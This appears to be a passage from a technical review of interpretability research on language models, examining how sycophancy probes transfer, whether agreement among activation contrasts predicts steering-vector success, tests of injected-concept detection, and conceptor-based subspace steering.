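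The researchers also tested the modes without personas. They wrote 80 scenarios in which the situation itself encouraged one kind of sycophancy or none, and a new probe distinguished the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Each kind had its own trigger, which weakens this evidence because a probe could tell a vulnerable friend from an angry boss without detecting anything about sycophancy. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text.

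Transfer from the persona prompts is more informative. The original probes, applied directly, distinguished the three kinds no better than chance at layer 18. The researchers then standardised the two sets of activations separately, which removes any constant effect of having a persona, and accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. This suggests that some of the differences between modes carried over to new wordings.

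But the common direction separates sycophancy from the honest baseline, not one mode from another. When the test included baseline scenarios, accuracy at layer 22 was 50%. It would have been about 86% if the probe had classified every baseline scenario correctly and kept its 82% accuracy on the rest. This suggests that the distinction between sycophancy and honesty transferred less well than the distinctions among the modes.

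### Telling a common state from a nuisance signal

The two readings make different predictions:

| Test | If the common part is a real state | If it is a nuisance signal |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral edits with the same length and tone | Little change along the common direction | A change similar to that in the original contrasts |
| New wordings that vary length and tone separately from the state | The contrasts still lie along it | The contrasts follow length or tone |
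| Steering along the common direction alone | The behaviour that the states share | No effect, or a change in style |

For sycophancy, neutral edits could include an equally long description of a person who loves gardening. New wordings could pair a short sycophantic persona with a long honest one, reversing the original difference in length. Researchers studying emotions removed the main components of neutral material from their vectors for a similar purpose. This is safe only if the neutral material doesn't vary in the concept being measured.

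Steering needs particular care because a direction can affect behaviour without representing the state it is named after. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the common part of the three failure contrasts pointed from wrong answers towards correct ones, but adding it lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. A more specific test of a sycophancy direction would compare questions in which the user states a false opinion with the same questions without an opinion. Adding the direction should make the model agree with the false opinion more often but have little effect on its answers to the plain questions.

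## Whether consistent contrasts steer a model better

Testing a steering vector requires generating and scoring many responses, while measuring how well its contrasts agree requires only stored activations. Agreement would therefore be useful if it predicted which vectors work. Across behaviours, agreement correlates with steering success to some extent, but prompts that raise agreement don't necessarily improve steering.

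### Agreement across 36 behaviours

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset concerns one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Every question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. The model reads each question twice, once with each answer ("A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No"). A contrast is the difference between the two layer 13 activations at the answer token, and the steering vector is the average of 250 contrasts.

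The researchers then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much it raised the model's raw score for the matching answer relative to the other answer. The average effect was positive for all seven kinds of training prompt, but the vectors lowered the matching answer's relative score on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the kind of prompt. In individual datasets this fraction ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector with no systematic effect should give about 50%. These figures include even tiny decreases, so the model's answer did not necessarily change.

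Braun and colleagues measured consistency by taking the cosine of each contrast with the steering vector. On datasets with higher cosines, steering had a larger average effect and pushed the model the wrong way on fewer questions. Braun extended the study in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), and reports that both rank correlations are statistically significant. If the contrasts are scaled to unit length, the average squared cosine is a lower bound on the leading component's share of their uncentred variance. The two are equal if the steering vector lies along that component.

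### Longer vectors and better-separated answers

Some of the correlation with effect size may come from the strength of the intervention. If $\bar{d}$ is the average of $n$ contrasts $d_i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $d_i$ and $\bar{d}$, then

$$\|\bar{d}\| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|d_i\| \cos\theta_i$$

For contrasts of a given length, better agreement therefore makes the steering vector longer. A typical cosine of 0.6 would make it three times as long as a cosine of 0.2. Braun and colleagues added the vectors without rescaling them, so datasets with better agreement also tended to be steered more strongly. The fraction of questions steered in the wrong direction is better evidence, because a moderate increase in a vector's length should enlarge most effects without reversing them. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would separate the effect of agreement from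 that of steering strength.

A second difference between datasets is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the vector and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the matching and non-matching answers, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Datasets with a higher $d'$ were also easier to steer, and $d'$ was correlated with agreement.

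The two measures differ because a question's topic can move both of its activations equally far along the vector, which makes the two classes overlap more without changing the contrast. Steering might work better because the contrasts are parallel, or because the usual spread of activations is small compared with the distance the vector moves them. It is hard to tell which explanation is right by comparing 36 datasets that differ in both respects.

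Braun also projected the activations onto directions from trained linear classifiers, and the two classes barely overlapped, even in a dataset that was hard to steer. However, he measured this separation on the 1,000 activations used for training, which a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions could almost always separate whatever their labels. The result is therefore only weak evidence of another behaviour that can be decoded but not steered.

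### Raising agreement with instructions

The prompt comparison is closer to an experiment because it changes the agreement while keeping the behaviour the same. In some of the seven versions, Braun put an instruction to show the behaviour before one copy of the question and an instruction to avoid it before the other. He recorded the activations either at the end of the prompt or after adding an answer.

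No kind of prompt steered consistently better than the others, even though instructions made the contrasts point in much more similar directions. When the prompt had an instruction but no answer, the average of 10 contrasts had a cosine above 0.95 with the full average in most datasets. With the original prompts, most datasets reached 0.95 by 150 contrasts. If the contrasts are equally long and equally similar to one another, these results require a pairwise cosine of almost 0.5 with the instruction and only about 0.04 with the original prompts.

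The likely reason is that each contrast with instructions includes the difference between the same two instructions, whether or not that difference concerns the behaviour. With the original prompts, if the matching answer is "A" in half the questions and "B" in the rest, the difference between the letters enters the contrasts with opposite signs, so it cancels in the average but lowers the cosines. If the letter difference were three times as long as the behaviour difference and at right angles to it, each contrast would have a cosine of only 0.32 with the average, even if the behaviour had exactly the same direction in every question. It therefore makes more sense to compare agreement between behaviours with the same kind of prompt than between kinds of prompt.

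Steering vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. They tended to work on the same datasets, but their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated.

### The size of the difference

A simpler predictor is how far apart the positive and negative examples are. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested this predictor on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, formatting habits, deception and imitations of public figures. Each steering vector came from five positive and five negative prompts combined with 20 questions. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the steered responses showed each behaviour.

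The size of the difference did not predict these scores. The ordinary correlation (−0.045) and the rank correlation (−0.122) were both indistinguishable from zero. However, the paper describes this difference inconsistently, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the behaviour scores of the positive and negative examples.

Even if the predictor was the difference in activations, the result is weak evidence about whether the contrasts share a direction. Suppose one behaviour's contrasts have length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with their average, while another's have length 2 and all point the same way. Both averages have length 2 by the formula above. The second average matches the change in every prompt, but only 4% of the squared length of each of the first behaviour's contrasts lies along their average.

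Noise also adds to the length of an average. Bas and Novak found that the difference between positive and negative examples shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved. We would expect this if extra examples cancel noise, so a large difference may partly reflect a small sample.

Braun, however, found longer contrasts in the datasets that were easier to steer. The two studies measured success differently, which may explain the disagreement. Braun used a fixed multiplier, so a longer vector generally had more effect. Bas and Novak tried a range of strengths and found that behaviour scores rose and then fell as the text deteriorated. A longer vector may simply reach that peak at a lower multiplier.

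The type of behaviour mattered more than the size of the difference. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but can't supply knowledge such as the details of Marie Curie's life. They didn't measure how well the contrasts agreed, so we can't tell whether those for public figures were less consistent.

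### Directions that turn between questions

An overall measure of agreement doesn't show why contrasts disagree. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the question. They studied 20 concepts, such as humour, hedging and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models. For each concept, they combined five pairs of instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 contrasts at every layer.

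They define a concept's granularity as

$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

where $A$ is the mean cosine over all pairs of contrasts and $\gamma$ is the mean cosine over pairs that share a question. They average this ratio across layers. If the direction turns from question to question, contrasts for the same question should agree better than contrasts in general, which makes $G$ larger than 1. Granularity is a ratio, so it can be close to 1 even when all the cosines are low.

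For each concept, the researchers searched for the best layer and steering strength. They scored each attempt by averaging a language model's ratings of how strongly the responses showed the concept and how coherent they were. Across all 60 concept-model pairs, granularity had a rank correlation of −0.46 with the best score, so concepts whose direction turned more were somewhat harder to steer.

The same 20 concepts appear in all three models, so the 60 results are not independent. The correlations, calculated separately for each model from the published tables, are −0.38 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.51 for Gemma 2 2B. Some concepts score badly for reasons unrelated to steering. For example, apathetic answers received low coherence ratings even when instructions alone produced them. But the correlation in Gemma 3 27B is still −0.40 after subtracting the average score for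 prompting, so these low scores don't explain the pattern.

Granularity doesn't isolate the effect of the question, though. In Gemma 3 27B, half the concepts have values below 1, meaning that contrasts for the same question agree less than contrasts in general. Two contrasts for the same question always have different instructions, whereas about a fifth of the pairs from different questions share their instructions. If the question had no effect, and pairs of contrasts had a cosine of 0.8 with shared instructions and 0.4 without, granularity would be about 0.83. A low value may reflect disagreement between instructions rather than a direction that is stable across questions. Comparing only pairs with different instructions would remove this problem.

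Robertson and colleagues also divided the variation around the average contrast into parts. The question accounted for 42%, the instructions for 16%, and the combination of question and instructions for the remaining 42%. With 100 questions and five sets of instructions, the question would account for about 20% even if all 500 contrasts were unrelated, because the average of five contrasts differs between questions by chance. Roughly 10 of the question's 42 percentage points could come from the same variation that appears in the remainder. The other 32 are good evidence that the direction depends on the question.

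One experiment averaged the contrasts for each question, centred these averages and steered the model with their leading component. Over eight concepts, this component scored 18.8 points lower on average than the ordinary steering vector and seemed unable to produce the concepts. Its cosine with the ordinary vector was only 0.04–0.12. This behavioural result illustrates how centring can remove the concept and leave only the differences between contexts.

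### Whether the right vector is just hard to find

Despite the correlation with granularity, Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. The best layer and strength differ between concepts, so a study that fixes both could make a concept look impossible to steer. Braun and colleagues used layer 13 and mostly a multiplier of 1, which could explain some of their failures.

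Some evidence supports this view. In Gemma 3 27B, the concept with the highest granularity, frequent references to books and other media, still scored 87.6 with a single vector, compared with an average of 89.5 for prompting. However, Bas and Novak cite a study by Tan and others in which many behaviours remained hard to steer at every layer and strength.

Agreement between contrasts can also help choose a layer to steer. Robertson and colleagues ranked the layers by the mean pairwise cosine of contrasts at the last token of the prompt, then searched only the top 15. This reduced the average number of attempts to reach 95% of a search's best score from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no change in the best score. The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations, by up to 10.8 points. Since middle layers often steer well anyway, searching 15 middle layers would be a useful comparison.

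### Reversing an injected vector

Agreement between contrasts can't prove that they affect behaviour through the same direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" and "justice" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked it whether it detected an injected thought. The model sometimes detected one, and with this prompt it never reported one when nothing had been added. The researchers divided 500 concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often.

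Suppose detection depends on a single linear direction $g$, so that the model reports an injected vector $v$ when $v^\top g$ is above a threshold. The threshold can't be negative, because adding nothing gives $v^\top g = 0$ and the model then reports nothing. For any two concept vectors $A$ and $B$,

$$(A-B)^\top g = -(B-A)^\top g$$

If either $A-B$ or $B-A$ has a positive component along $g$, the other has a negative one, so at most one of them can trigger detection when injected.

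Both did so in 23.3% of 1,000 random pairs of concepts from the more detectable group, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs from the other group. A single direction with a threshold can't explain these results.

The test leaves open another one-dimensional explanation, that the model responds to any large movement along one line, in either direction. Another experiment makes this less likely. The researchers took the difference of means between the two groups of concept vectors and exchanged components along it. When they gave a detectable concept the component of a less detectable one, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept the original component and exchanged everything else, the rate fell to 44.4%, so both parts of the vector mattered. They also removed this direction from the detectable concepts and found three more directions, at right angles to one another, that could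 each trigger detection on their own.

In a principal component analysis of the 500 concept vectors, scaled to unit length, the first component explained 18.4% of the variance. The minimum for 500 vectors is 0.2%, so the vectors share a substantial common axis. This axis had a cosine of 0.97 with the difference between the two groups, and the words associated with its ends suggest a contrast between factual knowledge and confusion. The axis is therefore related to detection, but the reversal and exchange tests show that detection doesn't depend on it alone.

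The paper traces these routes to features in the layers after the injection. Different concepts activate different early features, but those features suppress the same later features, which normally make the model answer "No". As with refusal, several directions seem to affect one later decision.

### When one vector isn't enough

Some causes of low agreement are easy to fix. Robertson and colleagues found that scaling contrasts to unit length before averaging improved steering for 12 of the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The largest gain was 6.5 points, for references to the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few contrasts were about ten times as long as the rest. Removing instructions that disagreed with the others helped less often. This method was selected in a short trial for only 6 of the 60 combinations, and the largest gain was 3.2 points.

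If the direction still varies from question to question, a researcher could use a separate vector for each kind of input or calculate the vector from the input. Robertson and colleagues recommend such methods for concepts with high granularity but don't test them. A researcher could also use a subspace, which can retain several directions.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested a version of the subspace approach. They collected activations for 100 pairs of sentences with opposite values of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. With $R$ as the average of $xx^\top$ over these activations, the conceptor is the matrix

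$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

$C$ multiplies an activation's component along each eigenvector of $R$ by $\sigma_j/(\sigma_j + \alpha^{-2})$, where $\sigma_j$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. It therefore keeps nearly all of the component in directions where the training activations are large and shrinks it elsewhere. $\alpha$ controls how many directions it keeps. To steer a model, the researchers replaced an activation $h$ with a multiple of $Ch$, or with a mixture of $h$ and $Ch$.

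They measured how often steering raised a response's score for the concept on 500 new prompts, where 50% would mean no overall effect:

| Concept and model | Conceptor | Difference from neutral text | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 56% | 56% |
| Political leaning, Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Depression, Gemma 2 2B | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Sentiment, Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 56% | 61% |
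| Political leaning, Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 48% | 51% |
| Depression, Gemma 2 9B | 57% | 55% | 55% |

With 500 prompts, a result within about four points of 50% could easily be due to chance. The advantage is clear for sentiment in both models and for political leaning in the larger one, but small or uncertain in the other cases.

Conceptors also seemed to damage the text less. Mixing $h$ with $Ch$ produced repetitive or incoherent text in 13% of settings, compared with 30% for the difference vector and 58% for the mean activation. But replacing $h$ entirely with $Ch$, which usually steered better, produced such text in 38% of settings.

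Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues computed the difference vector in this comparison by averaging both poles of the concept and subtracting the average for neutral sentences. For sentiment, this largely cancels the difference between positive and negative, leaving a vector towards emotional language in general. The results therefore don't show that a conceptor steers better than the usual contrast of positive minus negative, the kind of vector Braun and colleagues used.

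Conceptors had little advantage in layers where one component dominated, as we would expect if their benefit comes from keeping several directions. But the researchers measured this dominance on whole activations, not contrasts, so a large first component might be something that all the sentences share, unrelated to sentiment or politics.

The conceptors may also retain much more than the concept. With $\alpha = 10$, they kept the equivalent of 196–198 directions in the Gemma models, out of a maximum of 200 for 200 sentences, which is nearly everything those sentences span, including their topics and wording. A conceptor built from 200 unrelated sentences would show how much of the benefit depends on the concept and how much comes from keeping activations close to those of ordinary text.
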